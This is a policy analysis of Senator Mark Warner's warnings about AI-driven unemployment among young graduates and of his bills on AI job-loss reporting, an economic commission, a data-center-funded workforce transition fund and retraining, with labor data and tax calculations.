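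A New York Fed study found that average unemployment among graduates under 29 rose from 3.1 percent in 2017 to 2019 to 3.7 percent in 2022 to 2025, according to CBS News. The study attributed 64 percent of the rise to remote work, The Daily Upside reported. Its proposed explanation is that managers find it harder to train beginners from a distance. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence for a link with remote work in 2026, but the gap in the Stanford data remained after researchers controlled for it. Even if AI had caused the entire 0.6-point increase in the New York Fed study, the effect would be much smaller than the rise Warner predicts.

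Another possible explanation is that colleges produce more graduates than employers need. Built In's *The Job Market Might Be a Mess* (2025) listed the number of graduates among possible causes, along with tariffs and immigration policy. Olson (2026) gives this some support in *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker*, which found that recent graduates lost their advantage over the average worker in early 2019, before the pandemic and ChatGPT. An oversupply could explain a long decline, but it doesn't easily explain why occupations exposed to AI fell behind others after 2022.

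Employers' explanations for layoffs are hard to use as evidence. Altman cautioned against taking them at face value in his February 2026 remark about "AI-washing." The investor Marc Andreessen went further and claimed that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do any of the jobs firms were cutting. Both men have a commercial interest in AI's reputation, but their complaint is plausible, and if they are right, counts of layoffs that companies blame on AI are too high. Such counts could also understate AI's effect because they miss hiring that never happens. Human resources executives cited by SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, saw AI's effects mainly in merged roles and in hiring that firms avoided. The payroll study avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on employers' explanations.

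### From fewer junior jobs to mass unemployment

The data support Warner's claim that firms are hiring fewer young people for work AI can do, and make it credible that AI is part of the cause. They don't yet show that very large numbers of those young people remain unemployed, which is the next step in his argument.

Amodei's warning about the loss of half of entry-level office jobs helps show how large that step is. He expected the losses within about five years, according to the November 2025 edition of *Canaries in the Coal Mine*. He forecast job losses and Warner forecasts unemployment, but a rough calculation connects the two. Of every 100 recent graduates in the labor force, about 95 have work, and New York Fed figures indicate that about 55 hold jobs that normally require a degree. If AI eliminated half of those 55 jobs and nobody who lost one found other work, their unemployment rate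 would rise from about 5 percent to about 32 percent.

That is within Warner's range, but the assumptions are severe. The 55 include nurses and teachers, whose jobs Amodei's warning did not cover, and the losses would have to happen by 2028, about two years before the end of Amodei's five-year period. The displaced graduates would also have to turn down or fail to get the kind of work that more than 40 percent of employed recent graduates already do. If half of them took such jobs, unemployment would be about 19 percent, and underemployment would be far higher than it is now.

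## What Warner proposes: counting AI job losses, a commission and a retraining fund

In a July 2026 Senate speech published by his office, Warner said Congress was debating AI with "surprisingly little real-time data" about its effect on workers. He had begun working on this problem in November 2025 with Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri. According to Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill*, the two cited Amodei's warning about entry-level office jobs and his forecast that overall unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent.

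### Asking employers to count

Their *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would cover every publicly traded company and federal agency. The Labor Department would have 180 days to decide which private companies must report as well, based on their workforce, value or effect on regional employment. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, an employer would have to report four numbers:

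- people it laid off because AI replaced or automated their work
- people it hired because it had adopted AI
- posts that someone held during the previous quarter and that it has decided not to fill because AI can do the work
- people it is retraining, or helping to retrain, because of AI

In each case the change must be "substantially due" to AI, a phrase the bill doesn't define. Employers would also give their industry code, and the Secretary of Labor could ask for more information. The Bureau of Labor Statistics would post a summary and the underlying data within 60 days of the quarter's end, so a layoff in January would appear by May 30. Every other quarter, the Labor Department would analyze AI's net effect on jobs. The bill sets no penalty for employers that fail to report.

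Unfilled posts matter most for graduates, and the bill defines them narrowly. A company that usually takes summer interns and decides in April to take none would report nothing, because nobody held those posts between January and March. A growing bank that dropped a plan for 50 new analyst jobs would also report nothing. Warner has said the government should count jobs that employers never offer, but his bill would count only some of them. Employers wouldn't have to report workers' ages, education or occupations either, so the published totals couldn't show how many of the lost posts would have gone to recent graduates.

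Representative Steven Horsford, a Nevada Democrat, introduced a House version in June 2026 with Sara Jacobs of California and James Moylan, Guam's Republican delegate. The text of the House *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has the same four counts and the same deadlines. Horsford backed it for a different reason than Warner. In *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (Office of Rep. Steven Horsford, 2026), he accused companies of using AI "as cover to push workers out." If he is right, some employers would overreport AI layoffs.

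### What happened when New York asked

New York has already tried a simpler version. Employers planning a mass layoff there must file a notice under the state's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act. In March 2025 the state's labor department added a checkbox to the notice asking whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers who check it must name the technology. More than 160 companies filed notices over the next year or so, and none blamed AI or automation, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026).

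Surprisingly, none of the 160 filings had a marked box. If automation had contributed to just 5 percent of them and every employer had answered accurately, the chance of seeing no marked boxes would be less than one in a thousand. Nationally, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts that employers attributed to AI between January and November 2026, or 21 percent of all the cuts it recorded, as Giella (2026) reported in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*.

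The two counts cover different areas and events, but employers' incentives probably explain some of the difference. Publicly blaming AI for job cuts can help a company's image, which is why some suspect "AI-washing," but saying so on a government form could bring bad publicity or a lawsuit. National Law Review also pointed out that New York had not changed the underlying law, so employers could reasonably wonder whether they had to answer and whether AI had to be the only cause.

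Warner and Hawley's bill would make the duty to report clear, but employers would still find it hard to decide what to report. Employment lawyers writing in *Navigating Workplace AI When Federal, State Policies Clash* (Law360, 2026) thought the answer might be obvious when a chatbot replaces a worker, but much less so when AI saves many employees a little time and the company later cuts staff during a bad year. They also questioned the value of totaling reports from employers who each interpret the test differently. New York's experience suggests that the federal totals would be too low, at least without a clearer definition and some enforcement.

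Other states will soon provide a better test. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on September 30, 2026 that requires employers to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) notes that the law does not change the penalties or the size of layoff covered. Giella reports that the California law takes effect in July 2027 and that Connecticut's disclosure rules took effect in October 2026.

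New York's legislature went further in June, passing a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report annually on AI's effects (*Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, The Post-Journal, 2026). In late August, its sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it (*Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, New York State Senate, 2026).

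### Surveys and voluntary data

Some of Warner's other data proposals don't require employers to identify the cause of a job loss. In a March 2026 letter, he, Hawley and seven other senators asked the Labor Department, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau to add AI questions to the monthly household survey and to follow a new group of young Americans for years (*Bipartisan Senators Push for Better Federal Data on AI's Impact*, Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). They also asked the agencies to record the occupations and wages of workers who are hired and workers who leave. Those records could show a fall in the hiring of analysts or programmers even if no company attributed it to AI.

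Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, signed that letter. The Office of Sen. Mark Kelly (2026) published a separate appeal to the Senate's spending committee for $10 million to enlarge the household survey, $20 million to modernize it and $8 million for better AI questions in a Census Bureau survey of businesses. A larger household sample would make monthly estimates of the unemployment rate for young graduates less erratic, which would help settle the argument over Warner's forecast.

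In April 2026 Warner and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Under the bill, AI companies and their business customers could voluntarily give the Labor Department combined figures on how people use AI, broken down by type of task, place, age group and date. The figures would have to be at least 91 days old. Federal agencies could not hold a company's refusal to take part against it, but the department could go to court over data that a company knowingly misrepresented.

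Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all support the bill, according to *Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI's Impact, Guide Lawmakers* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). It would require little of them. Data on AI use can't show who lost a job. A rise in AI-written code in Virginia, for example, could mean that programmers were getting more done or that firms needed fewer of them. A less prominent clause would be more useful for Warner's purposes because it would set up a working group to publish labor data that combines age with occupation, so researchers could track entry-level workers without relying on a private payroll company.

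The bill's findings are also much less alarming than Warner's speeches. They describe AI's most immediate effects as coming through changes to tasks, skills and workflows "rather than through the wholesale elimination of occupations." A month earlier, Warner had said junior analysts' jobs were already gone.

### A commission with subpoena power

In March 2026, Warner and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, proposed a commission to recommend laws in response to AI's economic effects. The *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would have the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House each appoint three members, and the two minority leaders each appoint two. One of each leader's appointees would be a sitting member of Congress, and the other six appointees would be outside experts in AI, education, retraining or taxation. Four deputy cabinet secretaries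 would join without a vote.

The bill calls for "consensus" recommendations but lets a majority decide, and a party that controlled both chambers would have picked six of the ten voting members, a majority. The two co-chairs, one from each party, would sign subpoenas for witnesses and documents. The commission could use these subpoenas to get hiring plans and sworn testimony that would test Warner's claim about executives' private forecasts.

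An interim report would be due seven months after the bill became law. It would estimate how AI will change employment in each detailed industry over five and ten years, give the commission's confidence in those estimates, and forecast federal revenue. Both periods are longer than the two or three years Warner's warning covers. The final report, due at 13 months, would recommend changes to education, retraining, unemployment insurance and taxes. Even if a new Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the final report would not be due until April 2028, after Warner's earliest deadlines.

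### Who should pay

Warner first proposed that AI companies fund retraining. In November 2025 he told Birnbaum and Seddiq that large AI companies should cover "70 to 80%" of the cost of a major retraining program for five years and help design it. At the Hill and Valley Forum in March 2026 he suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI pay for business students to switch to nursing, Munis reported.

By then he was also considering a tax on data centers to help workers through the transition, an idea described in TechCrunch's *A 'pound of flesh' from data centers*. He had considered charging chipmakers, AI developers or big users such as financial firms, but called data centers "the easiest place to extract the pound of flesh," according to Blockport's *Sen. Mark Warner floats data center tax for worker retraining*. His argument is about convenience, and a bank that replaces its junior analysts with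 AI may own no data center, although its suppliers could pass on some of the tax.

The July bill, the *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would raise money more narrowly than a new tax, by denying AI data centers bonus depreciation, a rule that lets a company deduct much or all of the cost of equipment at once instead of over several years. It covers data centers that have at least one graphics processor and devote at least 20 percent of their space or capacity to AI. (Space or capacity is presumably what the bill means, but its text says only "20 percent of which.") The change would last five years and apply to equipment that companies start using after the bill becomes law. Each year the Treasury would transfer the resulting increase in revenue to the fund.

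Suppose a profitable company buys $100 million of servers every year. A 2025 tax law lets it deduct the full cost immediately. Without that break, it would deduct each purchase over six tax years under the usual schedule for computers, starting with 20 percent in the first year and 32 percent in the second. The corporate tax rate is 21 percent.

| Year | Deduction with the break | Deduction without it | Extra tax |
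|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100m | $20.0m | $16.8m |
| 2 | $100m | $52.0m | $10.1m |
| 3 | $100m | $71.2m | $6.0m |
| 4 | $100m | $82.7m | $3.6m |
| 5 | $100m | $94.2m | $1.2m |

The extra tax shrinks because deductions from earlier purchases accumulate. It totals about $37.8 million over five years, but the company gets all of it back later as it claims the remaining deductions. The company's real cost is the delay, which at 5 percent interest comes to about $1.7 million on each $100 million purchase. The fund would therefore mostly spend money that the Treasury had received early, and later budgets would have to make up for the lower tax revenue that follows.

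If the company built faster and doubled its purchases in the second year, the extra tax that year would be $26.9 million instead of $10.1 million. The fund could be large during a building boom and then shrink quickly, whether or not displaced workers still needed help. The bill sets no target for the fund's size, and Congress would still have to approve the spending through its annual budget process.

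Another of Warner's July bills, the Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, complicates the plan. It would let AI data centers keep bonus depreciation if they earned a Gold or Platinum rating, the top two, for environmental design, according to *A Framework for America's AI Future* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Congress could not offer that incentive if it denied the tax break to every AI data center, and offering it would reduce what the fund collects.

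Kelly's 2025 plan, *AI for America*, proposed that leading AI companies pay into an "AI Horizon Fund" to support workers and energy infrastructure. This more direct charge is closer to Warner's original idea, because the companies would give up the money permanently.

### What the fund would buy

A National Workforce Transition Board would advise on how to use the money. One third of its appointed members would represent business, one third labor, and one third government, colleges and local workforce boards. Warner's framework describes the board as administering the funds, but the bill leaves spending decisions to the Secretary of Labor.

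The money could pay for better labor data, individual training accounts, tuition, partnerships between employers and colleges, and grants to employers that keep or redeploy staff. It could also support trials of wage insurance, apprenticeships and the portable benefits Warner has promoted since 2015. Local workforce agencies would run the training accounts and pay approved providers directly.

The priority groups include recent graduates and entry-level workers facing weak hiring, people on unemployment benefits, and workers whose hours or pay have fallen sharply. The Secretary would identify these groups from evidence such as unemployment claims and trends in entry-level hiring. Nobody would have to prove that AI caused their difficulties. This avoids the problem with New York's checkbox, and it would help people even if economists never agree on how much of the damage AI caused.

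Students who receive the tuition grants would pay a third of the course price when they enroll and another third if they don't finish. The rule might discourage casual sign-ups, but it has no exception for students who leave because of illness or a job offer. It could also deter the indebted, jobless graduates Warner is most worried about.

The employer grants would do little for those graduates, because the grants are for workers whose existing jobs AI is expected to change. The Investing in American Workers Act, which Warner first introduced in 2017 and reintroduced in December 2025, has the same limitation. The 2017 bill offered employers a tax credit worth 20 percent of any increase in training spending above their average for the previous three years. Under that formula, a firm that had averaged $200,000 and now spent $250,000 would earn a credit of $10,000, while a firm that spent $250,000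 every year would get nothing.

Warner defends the training credit by arguing that the tax system often makes it easier to invest in machines than in people. But companies can generally deduct training costs in the year they pay them, so bonus depreciation mainly lets them do the same for equipment. The stronger argument for a credit is that rivals may hire away the workers a firm has trained.

### Does retraining work?

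Warner told the Hill and Valley audience that government retraining programs such as Trade Adjustment Assistance "have mostly been bullshit," Munis reported. Four months later he proposed a fund largely devoted to retraining.

The bill tries to avoid some of the older programs' faults. Training providers would have to report completion, employment and earnings, and partnerships would get priority if employers promised to interview or hire graduates. But much of the money would go through the same local agencies and approved providers that existing federal training uses. AI companies would not have to design courses or hire graduates, though Warner had earlier demanded their help.

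The evidence on Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962 for workers who lost jobs to imports, is more favorable than his remark suggests. A 2012 evaluation by the research firm Mathematica supported his view, finding that participants still earned less than similar laid-off workers four years later. But people who joined the program may have had worse prospects from the start.

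Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) dealt with that problem by using differences between the government investigators who decided which groups of workers qualified. Some approved applications more readily than others, so whether similar workers qualified depended partly on chance. Workers who got into the program because of a lenient investigator earned about $50,000 more over ten years, though the annual benefit faded.

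Hyman's result is a good reason to reject the claim that retraining never works. It is weaker support for Warner's fund, because most workers in the trade program were experienced and had lost manufacturing jobs. Training can help a graduate qualify for an existing nursing job, but it can't create junior analyst posts. Warner has also said that even industry leaders don't know what young people should train for.

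### Why not stop building data centers?

Warner presents his approach as an alternative to the moratorium on AI data centers that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March 2026. He argued that a halt would give China an advantage in AI, according to Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026). He prefers to let construction continue under stricter rules. Potomac Local's *Warner Seeks Guardrails on Data Center Power Costs* (2026) reported that he was co-sponsoring a bill by Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland to make data centers pay the costs they impose on the electricity grid.

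Sanders has argued that a pause would give democracy time to catch up with the technology and help spread its benefits beyond the very rich. A pause would also give Congress leverage, because companies that could not build without safeguards would have a strong reason to accept them. Warner's tax change would give them much less reason to negotiate. The dispute matters in Virginia, Warner's own state, which has more data centers than any other. Virginia has long exempted them from some taxes, but pressure for a moratorium was growing and state lawmakers were considering repealing the exemption, Axios reported in *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026).

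Neither approach would do much for graduates by 2028. Existing data centers run the AI tools that employers use for junior work, so a halt to construction would not bring those jobs back. Warner's objection about China concerns national power and doesn't address the argument about leverage.

### Where the bills stand

None of Warner's bills on AI and work appears to have become law by early December 2026.

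| Bill | Introduced | Main partner | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (S. 3108) | Nov 2025 | Josh Hawley | Senate health and labor committee; House version introduced June 2026 |
| Investing in American Workers Act | Dec 2025 | | Introduced |
| Economy of the Future Commission Act (S. 4046) | Mar 2026 | Mike Rounds | Senate commerce committee |
| Workforce Transparency Act (S. 4476) | Apr 2026 | Ted Budd | Senate health and labor committee |
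| National Workforce Transition Fund Act | Jul 2026 | none | Introduced |

Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it. The three data and planning bills have Republican partners, which should make them easier to revive than the fund.
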